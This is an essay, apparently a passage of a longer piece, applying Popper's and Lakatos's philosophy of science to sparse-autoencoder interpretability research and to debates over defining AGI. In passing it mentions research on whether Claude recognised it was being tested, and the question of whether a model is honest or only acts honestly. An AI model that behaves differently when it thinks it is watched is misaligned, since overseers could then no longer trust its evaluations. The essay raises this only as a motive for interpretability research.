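A single SAE that beats a linear probe at detecting harmful requests would refute the universal claim that no SAE does. The same result would prove the existential claim that such an SAE exists, but no finite number of failures can refute that claim, because an eleventh setting might succeed after ten have failed. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation, so he excluded unrestricted existential claims from science.

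To make the claim refutable, its defender has to limit the versions, the budget and the scale. They could say that at least one of 12 listed SAE designs, trained on Gemma 2 9B for at most 1,000 hours on one graphics processor, will beat the linear probe on new phrasings. If all 12 failed in fair tests, this claim would be refuted. Without limits on budget and scale, the defender could always blame a failure on too little training or the size of the model. The bounded claim may be false even if some other SAE works.

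Failures can still lower confidence in an unbounded claim. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 50% chance that a method works at some model size. If it does, they think there is a 40% chance that it starts working by 10 billion parameters, a 30% chance that it starts between 10 and 100 billion, a 20% chance between 100 billion and a trillion, and a 10% chance only above a trillion. The table shows how these probabilities change if fair tests keep failing.

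| Largest model on which the method has failed | Confidence that it works at some size |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 |
| 10 billion parameters | 0.38 |
| 100 billion parameters | 0.23 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 0.09 |

Each failure rules out part of what the defender expected, though none refutes the claim. If the defender keeps the claim's probability at 0.5 by saying after each failure that the method probably needs a model ten times larger, they have replaced their forecast instead of learning from the result. Readers can detect this only if the defender wrote down the original forecast.

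### Neptune, Vulcan and ad hoc rescues

Popper allowed scientists to add assumptions after a failure only if the additions made the theory easier to refute, by ruling out more possible observations than before. An added assumption is ad hoc if it explains the failure but leads to no new prediction that anyone can check. Popper's model of a good test was the 1919 eclipse expedition to check Einstein's theory. In a passage reproduced in *Heads I win, tails you lose?*, he pointed out that the theory was incompatible with results that "everybody before Einstein would have expected".

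By this standard, proposing Neptune was a good way to rescue Newton's theory, because Adams and Leverrier told observers where to look. Leverrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain the drift in Mercury's orbit. This proposal was false, but it was as respectable as the first when he made it and not ad hoc, because anyone with a suitable telescope could search for the planet. It would have become ad hoc if Leverrier had responded to every failed search by claiming that Vulcan was darker than he had previously said.

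Mercury also shows that a small anomaly can come from a fault in the central theory. Gillies reports that in 1898 Newcomb put the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit at 41.24 ± 2.09 arcseconds per century, or less than an eightieth of a degree. Astronomers had good reason to blame a minor auxiliary assumption for such a small discrepancy. But Einstein's replacement for Newton's theory gave 42.89 arcseconds, which is within Newcomb's margin.

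Parrish and colleagues suggested that their first debate experiment had failed because it lacked rebuttals. This explanation turned out to be wrong, as did the proposal that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit. Suggesting it was still good science, because it gave the researchers something to test next and they accepted the result.

### Lakatos on research programmes

In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos extended Popper's idea from single theories to long lines of research, which he called research programmes. Each has a *hard core* of claims its members agree not to abandon, surrounded by a *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) explains that when a prediction fails, members blame the belt rather than the core. For SAE research, the core might be that language models represent concepts as directions, that few concepts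 are present at once, and that a sparse dictionary can recover them. The belt would include the number of latents, the L0, the training data and the benchmarks.

Lakatos thought it reasonable to protect the core in this way as long as the programme remained progressive. A programme is *theoretically progressive* if each change to the belt predicts something new, and *empirically progressive* if some of these predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if researchers only adjust the belt to fit results they already have. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) quotes Lakatos's test, which is whether a programme can "anticipate theoretically novel facts in its growth". Positing Neptune was progress in both senses. Positing Vulcan was only theoretical progress, because astronomers never found the planet. Positing a Vulcan too dark for any telescope would have been neither, because it would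 have predicted nothing new to observe.

Lakatos required every change to a theory to predict something new, but he required the predictions to succeed only occasionally, because he believed that all theories face anomalies from the start. One failed redesign of SAEs therefore does not make the agenda degenerate, but a long series of redesigns would if each explained the last failure and predicted nothing new.

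### Which theories have earned a defence

In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), the American psychologist Paul Meehl argued that a theory deserves Lakatos's protection only if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true, or nearly did. He compared such a record to money in the bank, which the theory's defenders can draw on when a prediction fails.

The invented debate experiment shows why precise predictions matter. Suppose the team uses 1,600 questions on each side instead of 400, so that the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the team predicts only that debate will help, the prediction is nearly certain to succeed if debate adds five points, but it also has an even chance of succeeding if debate does nothing. Success is therefore only about twice as probable in the first case as in the second. If the team instead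 predicts a gain of between four and six points, it will see such a gain 44% of the time if debate adds five points, but less than 1% of the time if debate does nothing. Success is now nearly 50 times as probable in the first case, so it is much stronger evidence for the idea behind the prediction.

By Meehl's condition, PPO's earlier success in commercial models justified defending it when it did badly on programming problems. SAEs had a weaker record. In their best-known success, Anthropic strengthened an SAE latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then kept bringing the bridge into its answers. This showed that SAEs could steer a model towards a known concept, but prompting and fine-tuning later turned out to do that better. Many SAE latents also had readable descriptions, but SAEs with partly random directions can achieve similar interpretability scores. In 2025,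 the record of SAEs therefore justified excusing some failures, but not a long run of them.

### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos never said how long a programme may go without success. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that the method is therefore no guide to action. A degenerating programme may recover, so a researcher can always argue for waiting longer. *String Theory and General Methodology* (2009) finds the same problem when it applies Lakatos's rules to physics, and concludes that they can justify both giving up and carrying on.

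Lakatos answered that a researcher may rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its poor record and the risk they are taking, and that journals and funders may rationally refuse to support it. He thereby conceded that his criteria set no deadline for abandoning a programme. Funders can still use them to judge which of two programmes has the better record today, which is often what they want to know. A deadline has to come from something else, such as limits on the money and time people are willing to commit.

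### What rescues cost

Probability theory shows why a series of excuses should make a core idea harder to believe, even when each excuse is plausible. Suppose an SAE researcher explains three failures by saying that the training data was unsuitable (R₁), that L0 was too low (R₂) and that the dictionary was too small (R₃). The probability that the core idea H and all three rescues are true is

P(H) × P(R₁|H) × P(R₂|H, R₁) × P(R₃|H, R₁, R₂).

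If each of the three added assumptions has a probability of at most 0.5, given the core idea and the earlier assumptions, then the probability that the core idea and all three assumptions are true is at most an eighth of the core idea's prior. With a prior of 0.5, it is at most 0.0625.

This limit applies to the package, and the core idea might still be true for other reasons. But if these rescues are the only way to reconcile the core idea with the failures, and the failures were certain if the idea is false, then confidence in the idea falls from 0.5 to 0.0625/0.5625, or about 0.11. A rescue lowers confidence less when there is evidence for it. For example, Smith and colleagues' experiments with chat data showed that unsuitable data was part of the problem, so R₁ was no longer a guess.

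The confidence lost in a rescue can also be regained if the package makes a new prediction that succeeds. Suppose the package predicts a new result that is 90% probable if the package is true and 10% probable otherwise. If the result occurs, confidence in the package rises from 0.11 to 0.53. If the package had predicted nothing, it could not have regained confidence this way.

Probabilities also limit how much an agenda can gain from success if its defenders learn little from failure. The prior must equal the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each outcome is. Suppose confidence is 0.5, an experiment has a 30% chance of success, and a failure would lower confidence only to 0.48. If x is the confidence after a success, then

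0.5 = 0.3x + 0.7 × 0.48,

so x is about 0.55. A researcher who would have moved to 0.8 after a success has to move to 0.37 after a failure. People who call a good result a breakthrough but a bad one uninformative are breaking this rule, unless they thought success very unlikely from the start.

### Matryoshka SAEs as a test case

Kantamneni and colleagues found that some redesigns of SAEs improved reconstruction but hardly helped detect concepts. The Matching Pursuit design is an extreme case. It chooses latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best matches the part of the activations not yet reconstructed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that on their artificial data it reconstructed activations well by fitting the noise from overlapping directions, without learning the true concepts.

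Matryoshka SAEs are more interesting because they target a particular fault. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) designed them to prevent absorption, in which specialised latents take over part of a general latent's role. For example, an SAE might have a latent for female names and then learn another for "Lily". It can then use one fewer active latent on "Lily" by leaving the general one off. The general latent then activates on every female name except "Lily", so a researcher who used it to detect female names would miss that one.

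Bussmann and colleagues blamed the training objective, which rewards the SAE for such savings. They replaced it with the sum of the errors of several nested dictionaries:

‖a − â₁‖² + ‖a − â₂‖² + … + ‖a − â₅‖².

On Gemma 2 2B, the reconstruction â₁ uses only the first 2,048 latents, â₂ uses the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Because â₁ can't use a later latent for "Lily", training favors keeping a general latent among the first 2,048 active on that name.

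If this diagnosis was right, absorption should fall, and reconstruction should get slightly worse because the SAE can no longer use the trick. With 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK design, and the SAE explained 70% of the variation in the activations instead of 72%. The predicted drop in reconstruction quality makes the diagnosis more convincing, because a vague promise of better SAEs would not have implied it. However, Bussmann and colleagues did not say they had expected this drop until they reported it.

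The fall in absorption shows that the redesign fixed the fault it was meant to fix. To show that it learned better concepts, researchers need measures that it was not designed to improve. Bussmann and colleagues reported gains on three:

- Sparse probing measures how well a few latents detect a labelled concept.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether switching off latents can remove a misleading clue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions.
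- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether switching off the latents for one class damages only the classifier for that class.

*SAEBench* (2025), the collection of tests that includes these measures, also found Matryoshka SAEs far better at separating concepts. But Karvonen and Nanda co-wrote both *SAEBench* and the Matryoshka paper, so this finding is not fully independent.

A year later, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that two of the three measures, SCR and TPP, were unreliable. When the tests switched off 500 latents, both scores fell over the course of training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On artificial data, Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true concepts, and SCR ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. TPP, at its standard setting, had almost no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true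 ones. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that involved concepts the SAE had room to learn. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure.

The gains on SCR and TPP are therefore weak evidence, and the remaining evidence comes from sparse probing and the artificial data. Matryoshka ranked first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, and its latents also matched the true directions most closely. This is its most independent success so far. But their data contain hierarchies, the structure Matryoshka was designed for, and it ranked last in Korznikov and colleagues' tests.

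By Lakatos's criteria, Matryoshka SAEs were a progressive change, because they came from a specific diagnosis and at least one consequence of it clearly held up. They appeared in the same month as DeepMind's negative results and addressed a fault researchers already knew about, so they were not a rescue from the 2025 failures. But they have not removed the agenda's main difficulty. Even on artificial data, they performed worse than linear probes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nothing in the design guarantees that two training runs will find the same features. Retraining an ordinary SAE from another seed reproduces only about 30% of its features, according to a result by Paulo and Belrose that Chanin cites.

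### Claiming less for SAEs

Another way to defend an agenda is to narrow it. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs failed at tasks where the researcher already knows the concept, such as detecting it or steering a model towards it, but are much better suited to discovering concepts that nobody specified beforehand.

One of their main examples is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes readers click on headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, picked the latents that best predicted the number of clicks, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or direct prompting of a language model did, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. Another example is a study by Lindsey and colleagues,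 who used a close relative of SAEs to examine how a model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", they found active features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it". This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before writing the second line, and further experiments on the model's internals supported this.

This difference makes sense because in discovery a researcher can check a suggested concept without using the SAE again, for example by labelling new headlines and counting clicks. An unreliable latent may therefore still suggest a true hypothesis, whereas every error matters in a detector. Peng and colleagues' explanation of the failures, that the SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, is weaker. A detector with less information can sometimes generalise better, which is what researchers had hoped for when they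 tested SAEs on new phrasings.

Most of the successes that Peng and colleagues cite came before the first version of their paper, in June 2025, so their distinction fits results that were already known. It also makes a prediction, as Lakatos would require. If SAEs are especially good at discovery, they should beat other discovery methods on new problems. The paper lists many candidate problems, such as finding which symptoms in medical records predict outcomes or which features drive an AI system's hiring decisions. It also cites a December 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, who used SAEs to find differences between versions of a model. This is the right kind of application, but Peng and colleagues do not report whether SAEs did better there than a simpler method.

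Neither success nor failure on tasks with known concepts would count against the narrowed claim, because Peng and colleagues say that SAEs may yet succeed there and cite some encouraging results. That is honest, but it means that only the discovery tasks can put the claim at risk. A suitable test would plant a hidden pattern in each of ten new datasets and compare SAEs with a current language model that reads the data directly. If the SAEs found no more of the patterns for the same cost, the narrowed claim would have failed on the tasks where it was supposed to be strongest.

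### Believing an idea and pursuing it

The dispute over whether to continue with SAEs is partly about evidence and partly about how to spend researchers' time. Meehl raised the second question in another paper from 1990, asking whether a theory is close enough to the truth to be worth amending, or whether researchers should "give it up as a bad job" and work on something else. A person can think an idea is probably false but still worth pursuing if success would be valuable enough, or think it is probably true but not worth another year of work.

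Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from the end of 2025, is mainly about what research to pursue. The company's interpretability team gave up on fully reverse-engineering models and turned to specific safety problems, measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and linear probes, designing new ones only if these fail, and setting a fixed time limit for open-ended exploration. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic, whose researchers were studying whether Claude Sonnet recognised that it was being tested. Adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

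Nanda had also lost confidence in the larger goal. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, said Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". But the team's recommendation to other researchers does not depend on that being true, because it was for more pragmatic work "on the margin", which is compatible with some people continuing the ambitious work.

Whether to continue a research agenda depends on the next project's chance of success as well as on confidence in the agenda. Suppose there is a 10% chance that researchers can ever learn a good dictionary for a large model, and that this would bring 100 units of benefit. If the next SAE project has a 5% chance of finding the dictionary, assuming it can be found, the project is worth 0.1 × 0.05 × 100, or 0.5 units. A project on probes with an 80% chance of gaining 5 units is worth 4, so it is the better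 choice. If the SAE project's chance were 50% instead, it would be worth 5 units and would be the better choice, even with the same confidence in SAEs. Someone who wants to continue should therefore explain why the next project in particular might succeed.

*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* argues for continuing to work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Its author says that SAEs did not help in their own research, but regards them as the best attempt so far to break a model's activity into concepts, and thinks that no one can fully understand a model without doing this. The author also suggests things to try, such as using earlier tokens to choose the latents, or training that choice by reinforcement learning. These are good reasons to run some experiments, but they are not predictions, and the post does not name a result that would make its author stop.

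Two of the post's arguments do lead to tests. Heap and colleagues found that the usual pipeline of SAEs and automatic descriptions appeared to work as well on untrained language models as on trained ones. The post attributes much of this result to the descriptions. If that is right, better descriptions should reveal a clear difference between trained and untrained models, and if they don't, the explanation fails. The post also suggests that models may not represent concepts as directions, and that SAEs might start working once researchers find the right alternative. Replacing that assumption would change the hard core, so success would support a new programme and count against part of the old one.

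Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who had helped to develop large SAEs, also defended the ambitious goal after DeepMind changed course. He argued that understanding a model's mechanisms can settle questions that observing its behaviour cannot, such as whether it is honest or only acting honestly. This is a strong reason to want such understanding, but not evidence that SAEs will provide it. Gao's own recent work pursues the same goal by a different method, training models with mostly zero weights so that their internal mechanisms would be simpler.

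A reader who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use. Newton could not have said beforehand what mechanics would be good for. This is a reason not to demand an application from every project, but it is still reasonable to ask for predictions. Newton's theory predicted the positions of the planets long before anyone used it to launch a satellite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) treats the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as separate orientations within interpretability, and cites recent calls for the whole field to make falsifiable claims. An ambitious project can make such claims before it is useful.

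### A charge of degeneration against AGI research

Critics sometimes use Lakatos's vocabulary against AI research as a whole. One charge concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Researchers once treated the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, as the standard for AGI. When language models began to pass informal versions of it, researchers switched to benchmark scores, and later to economic usefulness. By 2026 some academics were arguing that existing systems already qualified. The critics conclude that the field is degenerating, because researchers protect its core by changing the definition of AGI whenever the facts are inconvenient.

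Changing the definition of AGI can be an ad hoc rescue, as when a company predicts AGI by a certain date and then weakens the definition to claim success. But to show that a research programme is degenerating, a critic has to identify its hard core, the predictions that failed, and the changes to its protective belt that predicted nothing new. A definition of AGI describes a goal, and people who define it differently may share no hard core. When models passed informal Turing tests, no prediction failed. Researchers learned that the test was easier than they had thought and set a harder one, which puts their claims at greater risk of being refuted.

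OpenAI's 2018 charter defined artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The definition therefore was not a retreat from the disappointments of 2024, as is sometimes claimed. Some of the supposed failures are also out of date. Critics dismissed early high scores on ARC-AGI-1, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, because they had required enormous amounts of computing. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98% at $0.52 per task, a result verified by ARC Prize, which runs the test. A critic who answers that the puzzles never measured intelligence is also changing an assumption to protect their view, and should say which result would change their mind.

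*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) gives a fuller appraisal of the work Bowers criticises, the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. It states the programme's core, separates it from the hypotheses researchers test, and traces how researchers have responded to problems over time. Its authors work in the field and reach a favourable verdict, so a sceptic may suspect leniency, but the sceptic can check the verdict against particular predictions. The charge against AGI research cannot yet be checked this way, because it follows the history of a word rather than of particular predictions. A critic could make a better case by choosing a narrower claim, such as that larger models alone will reach a stated level of ability by a stated year, and recording what its defenders predicted each time they revised it.
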